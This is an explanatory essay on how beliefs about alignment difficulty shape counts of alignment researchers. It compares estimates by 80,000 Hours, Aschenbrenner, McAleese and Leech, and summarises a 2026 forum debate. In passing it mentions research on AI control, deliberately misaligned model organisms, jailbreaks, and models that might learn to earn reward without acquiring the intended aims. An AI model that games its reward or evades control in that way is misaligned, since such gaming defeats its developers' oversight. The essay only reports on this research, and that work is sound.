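# How Beliefs About Alignment Difficulty Change the Count of Alignment Researchers

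## What a quality-adjusted headcount is and why people make one

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. This includes future superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Well-informed observers disagree widely about how many researchers work on alignment. Some count several hundred people in technical alignment, while others who know the same organisations say that almost nobody works on it. Both can be sincere, because the second group counts only work it expects to help with superintelligence.

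Both answers appeared in a discussion on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that most people in AI safety do not work on making superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. They listed only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents as doing this work. They had met someone who assumed that a large share of the safety community did it, and wanted to correct that impression. They took no position on whether the division of effort was a mistake, and later called their original title unnecessarily provocative. One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, which is fewer than many would think but far more than almost nobody. Other readers named organisations missing from the list, but adding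 a few of that size would not close the gap. The commenter who gave the higher count expected lessons from present systems to stay important as systems grow more powerful, and so included the people learning them.

The two statements can even appear in the same text. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts 300 alignment researchers in the world and adds that barely anyone is attacking the core difficulties. Its reasons differ from those of Nguyen and Barnett, who put theorists near the top of their list. It discounts theory with little connection to actual machine-learning models, as well as techniques that work now but will predictably fail on superhuman systems. Two people can therefore agree that almost nobody works on alignment but disagree about whose work counts.

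### Terms and a worked example

A nominal headcount is the number of people whose jobs are described as alignment or AI safety work. It is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. Even this number depends on who is included. A strict rule includes only people whose formal position is full-time safety research. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, prefers a looser rule, which includes anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety and counts them in proportion to that time.

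A quality-adjusted headcount is the nominal headcount with each person weighted, usually between 0 and 1, by how much one person doing their kind of work is thought to help prevent catastrophe. The discount is one minus the weight. Nguyen and Barnett used no numbers, but their list roughly amounts to a weight of 1 for the people on it and 0 for most others. The one exception is research into understanding misalignment, which they wrote should perhaps count in part.

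Before anyone can assign weights, they have to sort the work into kinds. Five recur throughout the debate.

- Preference tuning trains a model on human or AI judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, an AI model supplies much of that judgement by applying written principles.
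- Reliability work makes deployed models honest, robust and obedient to their instructions. Participants in the 2026 discussion called it "production alignment".
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. Researchers hope to detect, for example, deceptive reasoning behind an answer that looks harmless.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, including under deliberate provocation (red-teaming). Closely related are "model organisms", models that researchers make misaligned on purpose so that they can practise finding and fixing the fault.
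- Foundational work is research on theory or methods meant to hold at any level of capability. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents, belongs here, as does ARC's programme.

Now take an invented field of 400 FTE, and an observer who doubts that work on current models will help much with superintelligence:

| Kind of work | FTE | Weight | Adjusted FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
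| Preference tuning and reliability work | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Interpretability and evaluations | 150 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Foundational work | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

The adjusted total is 130, about a third of the nominal figure. A second observer who thinks the everyday work matters most might give the same researchers in the three rows weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and get a total of 325.

The sorting is also open to dispute. Scalable oversight, for instance, covers methods that help people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Nguyen and Barnett included some debate research in their short list. A commenter objected that debate does not scale indefinitely and only produces a training signal, so anyone who counts it has no clear reason to exclude other work on current models. The dispute over RLHF is older. Anthropic's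 *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges an ongoing argument over whether developing RLHF was "really" safety research and answers that it was, partly because Constitutional AI and later methods could not have existed without it. Anthropic sells models trained with RLHF and so has an interest in the answer, but whether those later methods depended on RLHF is a factual question.

### What "prosaic" means

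Much of the discounted work is called prosaic alignment, which means alignment work on current machine-learning systems and their direct successors. The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, whose research bet ARC pursues. In a 2016 passage that he quoted again in the 2026 discussion, he described prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all domains) as a system that could replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network with simple mechanisms for memory and attention, trained by some variant of reinforcement learning, would be enough. He concluded that alignment research should probably concentrate on this case.

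Christiano used "prosaic" to describe how AI would be built, without implying that it would be easy to align. In 2016 he thought that nobody would yet know how to align such a system. But AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his view that prosaic AI will be less hard to align than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think. People who share MIRI's view have since come to use the word dismissively. Work can also be both prosaic and foundational, as ARC's arguably is, since its theorists intend their methods for large language models.

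### Two meanings of difficulty

The weights depend on how hard people believe alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to bring an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions into line with human values well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned systems. "Well enough" can be read in two ways. The demanding reading requires a method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, while the more modest one requires it only to align systems capable enough to reduce the remaining risk, for example by doing further alignment research. A method can meet the second standard but not the first, so whether the people working on it count depends on which standard is used.

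The definition also combines effort with complexity, which don't always go together. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a scale in 2023 that illustrates this by comparing alignment with problems of known or notorious difficulty. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.) *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives rough figures for the three middle marks.

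| Mark on Olah's scale | What the estimate covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Safety work only, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | Rocketry leading to and including the Moon landings, 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | All work up to an eventual solution | 6,000–60,000 |

AI models produced most of these estimates, and the last rests on a guess at how far mathematicians have got, which the essay describes as very arbitrary. The order of magnitude is still instructive. P versus NP ranks above Apollo on Olah's scale, yet solving it may take about as much labour as making steam engines safe. It is harder because few people are qualified to work on it and money cannot readily buy the missing idea. The scale can therefore be read as a measure of the amount of work up to Apollo, but beyond that it measures how heavily success depends on a new way of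 thinking.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes another kind of difficulty. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had given anyone reason to consider, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could learn from the accident. If a first superintelligence escapes human control, nobody may be left to learn from the mistake, so even a problem that takes only a modest amount of work to solve could be fatal. One reader objected that a charitable interpretation of Olah's scale already includes this danger. Another had taken the scale to measure total person-hours, regardless of how they are spent. The scale is popular partly because it allows both readings, but this also means that a position on it does not determine how much anyone's work is worth.

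The amount of work alignment requires mainly affects how many people the field needs, while the kind of difficulty affects how much each current researcher should count in a headcount. Someone who expects an Apollo-sized effort, but of the same kind as today's engineering, can give nearly every current researcher a weight close to 1 and still think the field is far too small.

Nate Soares of MIRI takes nearly the opposite position in *A central AI alignment problem*. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. He regards it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made somewhat trickier because people must probably master it before they have spent much time with general intelligences. He is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the parts he considers central, above all keeping a system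 aligned when its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training. This amounts to a very large discount on the headcount.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, combines the two elements differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he puts training away easily detectable bad behaviour in the "trivial/steam engine" region and expects developers to manage it. He does not think the evidence rules out Apollo-level difficulty, because people can still check what current models do, and the harder problems begin when they no longer can. Yet the research he recommends for those problems includes interpretability, model organisms and scalable oversight, much of it experimental work on current models. Someone who expects hard problems ahead therefore need not discount such work unless they also believe it won't help solve them.

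The P versus NP position usually includes that second belief. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the belief becomes plausible if much current work will not carry over to superintelligence and success requires some abstract advance that at most a few people are pursuing. Most alignment work so far would then be wasted, or at best preliminary exploration. The essay expresses doubt about this, because safety in most fields has come from adding layers of precautions and fixing the gaps in them, and only rarely from a single discovery.

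### What the count is for

People make these adjustments because the size of a field affects what they think should be done next. If each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before, a new recruit adds more to a field of 130 than to a field of 325. Neglectedness, or how few people and how little money a problem already has, is one of three standard considerations for donors and people choosing careers, along with importance and tractability. Soares made the connection in a follow-up essay, where he reviewed current research proposals to explain why he considers the hard problem "currently neglected". A nominal headcount could not have supported that claim, because it would have included the people whose proposals he was criticising.

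The adjusted count also affects the choice between technical research and governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that control how AI is developed and used. A low count may be a reason to put the next researcher or dollar into the neglected technical work. It may also be a reason to fund governance instead, if so few people are on the right track that only slower AI development would give them enough time. MIRI, which once placed its hopes in mathematical research, now appears to put more of its effort into persuading people to pause AI development.

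Even without a headcount, beliefs about difficulty influence this choice. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the easier alignment is, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from people misusing well-aligned systems. If alignment is easy, it would therefore move resources towards preventing misuse and addressing geopolitical problems. Anthropic also expected to focus more on helping policymakers if alignment proved easy. If alignment proved practically unsolvable, it expected to warn institutions so they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

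Donors and planners therefore receive an adjusted headcount as a fact about the field, the number of people doing useful work, when every weight may depend on a belief about the problem. In the invented example, a view of what superintelligence will be like was enough to reduce the count from 400 people to 130, without any new information about those people. This leaves it unclear whether the adjustment measures the field or restates a view of the problem as a number of people.

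## Published headcounts and what each assumes about the problem

Published estimates of the size of the AI safety field range from a handful of groups to a few thousand people. Some of that variation comes from differing beliefs about how hard alignment is. The rest comes from poor data and decisions about whom to include, neither of which requires a view about superintelligence.

### Counting work on existential risk

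80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, estimated in January 2023 that about 400 people worldwide (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Such a catastrophe would mean human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. 80,000 Hours also estimated that roughly 800 more people worked in complementary roles such as operations, but this figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

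*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* combines three estimates to reach its figure of 400. The table gives the mean of each, with its 90% interval in brackets.

| Starting point | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
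| Stephen McAleese's count of organisations | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product), which limits the influence of one unusually high estimate. This gives about 312 technical researchers and 107 people in governance and strategy, or roughly 400 in all. Leech's technical estimate is about three times AI Watch's, most likely because of the academics.

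80,000 Hours used a fairly strict inclusion rule. It excluded people still training for a career in the field and engineers building AI systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve other purposes. It also counted only time spent on risks that could be existential, which left out much research on AI ethics and safety that addresses other harms, even though that research might help indirectly.

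The rule therefore gives a weight of 1 to direct work on existential risk and 0 to everything else. Applying it requires an outsider to be able to tell which work is direct, but doesn't require a view on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks RLHF will solve the problem could use it, and so could someone who thinks only new mathematics will, although they might disagree about which projects count as direct.

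The estimate took about two days and replaced an earlier one of 300, which had taken three or four hours. 80,000 Hours said the change reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field. It saw little reason to spend longer on the question, because a field of either size would be highly neglected. An error of a third makes little difference to that judgment, but a discount that cuts the count to a tenth might.

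David Krueger, an AI researcher who has led a safety group at Cambridge, objected to the estimate's framing. He argued that researchers do not know which work reduces existential risk most, and that any consensus is probably due partly to an insular community. He also argued that the count overlooks many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it includes. He said concern about powerful AI was spreading among those researchers without outside encouragement, and he did not want anyone to tell them they didn't count. He proposed working out which kinds of research especially help with existential safety and seeking agreement on this outside the existing community.

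The point about indistinguishable work undermines the count most. Suppose two people run the same experiment on whether a model resists manipulation, but only one does it out of concern about extinction. The rule may count only that person, although the two sets of results are equally useful. Motive can still be informative, since someone worried about catastrophe will probably choose a different next experiment. That might justify giving the other researcher less weight, but hardly a weight of zero.

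### A low count from an optimist

Two months later, in March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which estimated that machine learning researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by roughly 300 to 1. He took his figure of 300 alignment researchers from a recent post, apparently McAleese's, and thought it plausible on a generous count. His figure of at least 100,000 machine learning researchers was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference, ICML, in 2021. He thought the ratio was somewhat better at OpenAI, where about 7 of some 400 employees worked on the team for scalable alignment, meaning the alignment of systems more capable than humans.

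Aschenbrenner was more troubled by the research itself. He looked for work that addressed what he considers the core difficulty, supervision, and came with a plausible plan for solving it within about five years. Current methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and people will not be able to judge a superhuman system's work reliably. If such a system proposes a long business plan and thousands of lines of code, people may be unable to tell whether carrying out the plan would break the law.

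By this test he discounted nearly every part of the field. RLHF fails the test because it depends on human judgement. He respected interpretability but doubted that it would be ready if AGI came soon, and compared it to doing basic physics research when a nuclear reactor is about to start. He discounted the mathematical work at ARC and MIRI because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments. He thought the leading companies had the most plausible plan, which was to extend human supervision with AI assistance and then have roughly aligned systems help align their successors, but he found it embarrassing that the field had no better main plan.

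Aschenbrenner nonetheless called alignment solvable. He thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that the problem was hard, since an effort of the same size and quality could not have built GPT-4 either. He wanted researchers to look for methods that might still work on superhuman systems, such as a way to detect whether a model is being honest without relying on human supervision, and then test them on current systems. Like Soares, he discounted most of the field, but he did not regard the problem as extraordinarily difficult. He used his low count to argue for recruiting many machine-learning researchers, which would make little sense if the problem needed a rare kind of mathematical insight.

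One reader rejected the premise that alignment is solvable, arguing that people, companies and countries have conflicting values that no system could satisfy all at once. The reader also warned that belief in a solution encourages AI companies to go faster. If so, some alignment researchers should have a negative weight in the count. Another reader replied that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. The two readers therefore also disagreed about what alignment researchers were supposed to achieve.

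### Counting staff at safety organisations

McAleese later published the most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), in which he estimated about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the technical estimate he listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and judged the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its published research. He described the results as intuitive guesses. The active organisations in his list add up to 604 FTE.

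| Research area | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| All other areas | 48 |

The division is rough because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. All 40 people he counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, for example, although the company also studies misalignment and develops training methods. The miscellaneous category mixes scalable oversight with research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It also contains training programmes for new researchers and all 30 people he counted at Google DeepMind. Almost a third of the field therefore has a label too imprecise to weight.

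Counting researchers by organisation produces both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTE, compared with 10 in the list. The researcher also noted that many academics work on safety outside organisations labelled as safety groups, and thought the list omitted many Chinese groups. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

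Readers also questioned the low count of 85 people across the largest AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his previous count. If he keeps discovering people who had been in the field all along, the present figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200. But the estimates also rose because he changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in 2025 he gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding. Google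 DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This change raises the early estimates even if he found no one new, so the revisions are weak evidence for an undercount of that size. It also makes the 21% annual growth he calculated for technical staff uncertain.

McAleese's count depends least on beliefs about difficulty. An engineer at a company that protects chatbots from attack counts as much as a theorist at ARC. In effect every weight is 1, which would be correct only if all safety work helped equally. He did express a view of the problem in the discussion, where he compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and the Large Hadron Collider. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got the staff numbers for those projects from ChatGPT, and the comparison assumes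 that alignment resembles them. He also mentioned two extremes, the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which involved one.

80,000 Hours now gives a higher figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI. 80,000 Hours says McAleese's total of 1,100 may be an undercount because he included only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Its own estimate also covers a wider set of problems, including AI-assisted bioweapons, small groups seizing power, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Another of its pages, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, gives a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The 2023 figure of 400 and today's few thousand can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they follow different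 counting rules.

The counts also partly depend on one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. 80,000 Hours used McAleese's organisations for one of its three estimates in 2023 and still uses his work as a reference point, and Aschenbrenner apparently repeated McAleese's total. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviewed publications on hiring in the field up to late April 2026, found many gaps and noted that the only available sources were often outdated or unreliable.

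### Counting direct work on superintelligence

Nguyen and Barnett did not try to estimate a number. They published *PSA* on 12 June 2026 with a title stating that almost nobody was working on alignment, and later narrowed this to almost nobody "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They added in a note that much, and possibly all, of the other work in AI safety also aims at a future with aligned superintelligence, but less directly. They kept their list of groups but said they had no strong view on where to draw the line.

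In their account, less direct work includes tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, policy, demonstrations and AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. Nguyen and Barnett acknowledged that making current models behave well might help with the larger problem, and that many people align current models so that those models can help align later ones. The amended post therefore measures how directly people work on superintelligence and does not measure how useful they are. A reader who treats it as a quality-adjusted headcount is also assuming that indirect work is worth much less.

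Paul Christiano appears to have written the reply with a count of a few hundred people, since another participant credits him with its point. He included research on supervising capable systems, how training generalises to new situations, interpretability, and testing how models behave under provocation. He thought it reasonable to distinguish making AI systems more aligned from detecting and understanding misalignment, but needlessly confrontational to say that people doing the latter were not working on alignment. If someone asked him how best to work on alignment, he might suggest building model organisms.

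In his reply, Christiano agreed that the field had invested much more in small improvements than in methods that would keep working at any level of capability. He saw a real chance that the improvements would fail during a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, or would never work particularly well. He thought that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community all undervalued foundational work, and he regarded ARC's as some of the most promising. He rejected only the conclusion that other alignment work does not help. ARC pursues his own research approach, so he had no obvious reason to make other people's work look more important.

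#### Any capability level or the first superintelligences

*PSA* did not make clear whether it meant techniques that work at any level of capability or a more modest standard. One participant who asked about this suggested that techniques for the earliest superintelligent systems might be much easier to find, and could be sufficient if those systems have enough time to work out how to align their successors.

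The objection to including debate research in Nguyen and Barnett's list depends partly on whether a method must work at any level of capability. If it must, debate should probably come off the list, which would make it even shorter. If debate counts because it could help align the first superintelligences, there is a similar case for counting other ways of supervising capable models. Critics also argue that debate needs either doubtful assumptions or another technique, because a model might learn to earn its reward without acquiring the aims its developers wanted.

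The same participant noticed an ambiguity in what alignment has to achieve. Nguyen and Barnett wrote about systems that share human values or follow human instructions. As the participant understood them, ARC's intended techniques would allow a model to have harmful desires as long as it never acted on them. Someone who required shared values would therefore have to remove ARC, the first organisation on the list.

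#### Direct and indirect work

Another participant distinguished alignment from "meta-alignment", work that should make alignment easier to solve later. The participant counted Google DeepMind's interpretability team as meta-alignment because it expects its techniques to be useful for alignment but has no concrete plan for solving it. The participant also included much of the work at Anthropic, at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and at Truthful AI, which studies how language models come to behave as they do. The participant worried that researchers might be studying what is easy to study, but accepted that such work could eventually lead to alignment itself, and said the field's focus had quietly shifted toward it.

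This distinction describes a person's plan and doesn't measure the value of the work. Building a better microscope is indirect work on a disease, but it can matter more than another attempt at a cure. Christiano similarly wrote that better scientific understanding and measurement might be most of what alignment needs. Another respondent pointed out that training models to behave well, including with RLHF and Constitutional AI, could be part of a strategy to align each generation of systems in turn. He or she still agreed that only a small fraction of the AI safety field works on any version of superintelligence alignment.

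#### Whether work on current models can qualify

One critic of *PSA* asked why it counted researchers working on ARC's ambitious and speculative approach to interpretability but nobody who builds on existing methods. The critic also argued that people who make commercial models more honest learn how to supervise capable systems, though they often don't publish what they learn. Any contact with the most advanced current models seemed to disqualify a researcher.

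In a reply, one writer guessed at three reasons for leaving such people out. The first was that aligning superintelligence may differ so much from aligning current models that success with current models is little evidence of success with superintelligence. The second was that people whose goal is to align current systems may choose methods that work only because those systems are weak. The third was that the word "alignment" should refer only to very advanced AI. Evidence could support or undermine the first two reasons, but the third is a choice about how to use a word. The writer was not sure how far to accept any of them, and added that people inside AI companies probably have relevant private information but also incentives that could distort their judgement.

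The participants also drew distinctions within work on current models. One was willing to exclude people who adjust the written instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation, though they saw nothing wrong with that work for its own purpose. Few people who want to count research on current models would object, because researchers learn much less about how models generalise from adjusting instructions than from running an experiment.

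Participants then debated at length whether trial and error could solve alignment at all. One argued that theoretical alignment was in a slump because people had once expected AGI to require fundamental insights into intelligence, whereas developers had succeeded with computing power, data and experiment. The participant expected alignment to develop the same way. Others offered historical examples on both sides. Canning preceded germ theory by about 50 years and steam engines preceded thermodynamics by about 100, but Einstein derived general relativity largely from principles. One participant also claimed that calculated changes in shape had made aircraft a thousand to ten thousand times less visible to radar, while new materials contributed a factor of about ten.

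These examples leave out what happens after a failure. Another participant noted that an explosion that destroyed part of Alfred Nobel's work killed five people, and he could continue. Greater understanding might not be necessary for eventual success, but it improves the chance of succeeding on the first attempt. One person in the same discussion accepted that theory without experiment has a poor record but still preferred it, because experimenting on a superintelligence requires building something that could kill everyone. The reply was that research on weaker systems may still help, and that people can delay superintelligence only for so long. The participants disagreed about whether researchers can learn enough about dangerous systems from experiments on safe ones, and so about whether several hundred researchers should count, but not about who does what in the field.

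### Where the differences come from

| Count | Figure | Rule | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | About 400 | Direct work on existential risk from AI | Direct work is recognisable; no position on difficulty |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 | 300, few of them on the core problem | Technical researchers, then only those with a credible plan for superhuman systems | Current methods will fail, but machine-learning research can replace them |
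| McAleese, 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical | Staff at organisations focused on AI safety | None, though adding people together treats their work as equal |
| 80,000 Hours, current | A few thousand | People focused on the most important risks from AGI | Misaligned AI is one of several serious risks |
| Nguyen and Barnett, 2026 | A handful of groups | Direct work on aligning superintelligence | Aligning superintelligence is a separate task from aligning current models |
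| Christiano (apparently), 2026 | A few hundred | Research on aligning AI systems, including present ones | Much of what researchers learn now will remain useful |

If the suggested undercount is right, missing data could plausibly make the technical count too low by a factor of up to two. Definitions can change a total by a similar amount or more. Including governance nearly doubles McAleese's figure, and counting academics roughly triples one of the technical estimates that 80,000 Hours used. Better records would reduce the error from missing data. Stating who is counted would resolve disagreements over definitions, since people could see that their totals differ because only one includes governance, for example.

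The gap between the two sides in June 2026 is larger, and McAleese's data allow a rough estimate of it. ARC and the organisations he lists under agent foundations together have 12 people. Adding everyone he lists at Google DeepMind gives 42, although Nguyen and Barnett included only parts of it. A broader rule like Christiano's would include at least the people in interpretability, language-model safety, reinforcement-learning safety and theory, which makes 245, or 435 with the miscellaneous category. The broad count is therefore about 6 to 36 times the narrow one, although both use the same list of people.

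More complete data would not close this gap. Readers of *PSA* found that it was missing organisations including CORAL, Softmax, Truthful AI and Geodesic Research, but McAleese counts only 12 people across those four. He also recorded MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024, while Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in June 2026 that it still had a very small alignment team. Correcting that entry would add a few people to a list of a few dozen.

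Beliefs about difficulty explain only part of the gap, however. Nguyen and Barnett could agree with Christiano that work on current models is valuable and still leave it off a list of direct work on superintelligence, so their dispute with Christiano may be mostly about words. Someone who expects current methods to teach nothing about superintelligence disagrees with Christiano about the problem itself. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how a person's list would change given convincing evidence that present methods carry over. If they would add several hundred names, their count depends on a belief about difficulty, but if they would keep the same list and only think better of the people outside it, the count follows from their definition.

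## How a belief about difficulty becomes a weight

When a count depends on a belief about the problem, the belief enters through the weights. Let d stand for a difficulty scenario, meaning one account of how hard alignment is and where the difficulty lies. The quality-adjusted headcount in that scenario is

Q(d) = Σ nᵢ × wᵢ(d)

Here nᵢ is the number of full-time equivalents in one kind of work, wᵢ(d) is the weight that kind deserves if scenario d is true, and Σ adds up the products for all kinds. Only the weights depend on d.

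Take an illustrative field with 550 people in prosaic work and 50 in foundational work. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Prosaic weight | Foundational weight | Adjusted headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 1 | 0.5 | 550 + 25 = 575 |
| Hard world | 0.05 | 1 | 27.5 + 50 = 77.5 |

The total is more than seven times as large in the easy world as in the hard one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prosaic weight, because most people in this field do prosaic work. Doubling the foundational weight adds 25 people to the total, while changing the prosaic weight by 0.05 moves it by slightly more. Foundational researchers are about 8% of the nominal headcount, but they make up 4% of the adjusted total in the easy world and 65% in the hard one.

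The 0.5 weight for foundational work in the easy world is also a judgement. A method that works at any level of capability would work there too, but ordinary training would already be enough, so some of the effort would be redundant. Aschenbrenner's preference for experiment over theory in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* would support a lower weight.

Few people are certain which world they are in. Someone with a difficulty prior can multiply each scenario's weight by its probability and add the results. At even odds, the prosaic weight becomes 0.525, the foundational weight 0.75, and the total about 326. In this field, every ten percentage points of probability moved from the hard world to the easy one add about 50 people. A person who reports 326 may believe the right count is either 575 (in the easy world) or 77.5 (in the hard one), so the average describes neither world.

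### Leech's model of academic safety work

In 2020 Gavin Leech, whose estimate of the field's size 80,000 Hours used in 2023, built a model that shows where a belief about difficulty enters the calculation. He wanted to know how much academics outside the effective altruism (EA) community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, contribute to AI safety. His label "EA safety" covered organisations such as MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. To avoid double counting, it also included EA safety researchers at universities.

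For everyone else in academic AI, the model works in five steps.

1. Start with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000.
2. Estimate C, the share of their work that aims at making AI more capable, and S, the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing kinds of system.
3. Estimate two overlaps. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning control of AGI.
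4. Combine them into SR, the safety-relevant share of academic AI: SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).
5. Multiply the size of the field by SR, then cut the result by 80%, because Leech assumed that a unit of this work achieves 80% less than a unit of work aimed directly at AGI.

The term C × CS × SL covers people who set out to build better systems and help with safety along the way. Leech gives the example of robustness, because a system that breaks on noisy input is both less useful and less safe. The term S × SL covers people who set out to make current systems safe.

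SL appears in both terms, so the equation simplifies to SR = SL × (C × CS + S). The terms in brackets describe what academics do now, and an outsider could estimate them by reading academics' papers. SL, however, depends on what AGI will be like. With invented values of 90,000 academics, C = 0.8, CS = 0.05 and S = 0.02, the bracket comes to 0.06, so the equivalent of 5,400 people do work that helps with short-term safety. SL determines how many of those 5,400 count as alignment researchers.

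| SL | Researchers relevant to long-term safety | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 540 | 108 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If SL is zero, academic safety research adds nothing to the count, however much of it there is. Leech wrote that a continuous discount would be misguided if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem, because academic work would then have almost no relevance. His argument needs only what he called the weak mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will transfer to AGI. He also stated a weaker version, in which the work helps in any way, for instance by building up the field or persuading sceptical specialists that the problem exists. SL could then be above zero even if no technique transferred.

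Leech gave different grounds for the 80% discount, including the pressure on academics to publish, their administrative burden, and the objection that most of them are not trying to solve the AGI problem. He wanted a lower bound, so he set the discount high and left out advantages of academia such as experienced supervisors, influence on policy and government funding. He was less sure that the discount and the overlaps were separate. If someone has already chosen a low SL because academics aim at other problems, taking off another 80% for the same reason penalises the work twice.

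Leech concluded that academics could be contributing about as much as the EA community. He was confident that their contribution was notable but had little confidence in the specific estimates. He later judged that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

#### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, who now leads Redwood Research, replied by estimating the result directly instead of its parts. He thought EA safety did something like 70% of the value-weighted work, which suggested to him a discount much larger than 80%. He gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right on the relative contributions. His main reason was that alignment probably requires very focused attention, so research by people trying to do something else would not help much with the core problems.

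His 70% implies a weight for adjacent work once we specify the size of each group. Suppose A people do focused work with a weight of 1, and B people do adjacent work with a weight of w. The focused share of the value is A / (A + wB). Setting this equal to 0.7 gives w = (0.3 / 0.7) × (A / B), or about 0.43 × A / B. With 100 focused and 1,000 adjacent researchers, w is about 0.04. Leech's model uses 0.2, which would give the focused group only a third of the value.

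| Adjacent researchers for every 100 focused ones | Implied weight | Implied discount |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Shlegeris did not give group sizes, and the implied weight depends heavily on them. If there were only two adjacent researchers for every focused one, his 70% would match Leech's discount almost exactly. Inferring a weight from a share of the total therefore requires a nominal headcount, including the number of outsiders who do relevant work, which is the most uncertain part.

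Shlegeris also pointed to an apparent inconsistency. Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, then named two from the EA community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he happened to have come across. He added that he had used headcounts because they were easy to get, although value weights were clearly better.

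Other readers' views on how much focus matters varied even more. One was unsure whether working on a relevant topic without knowing about existential risk makes the work 10% or 98% less useful, a range of weights from 0.9 down to 0.02. Another expected academics who are free to follow their interests to make progress on fundamental questions by chance, so focused organisations would have no special advantage there.

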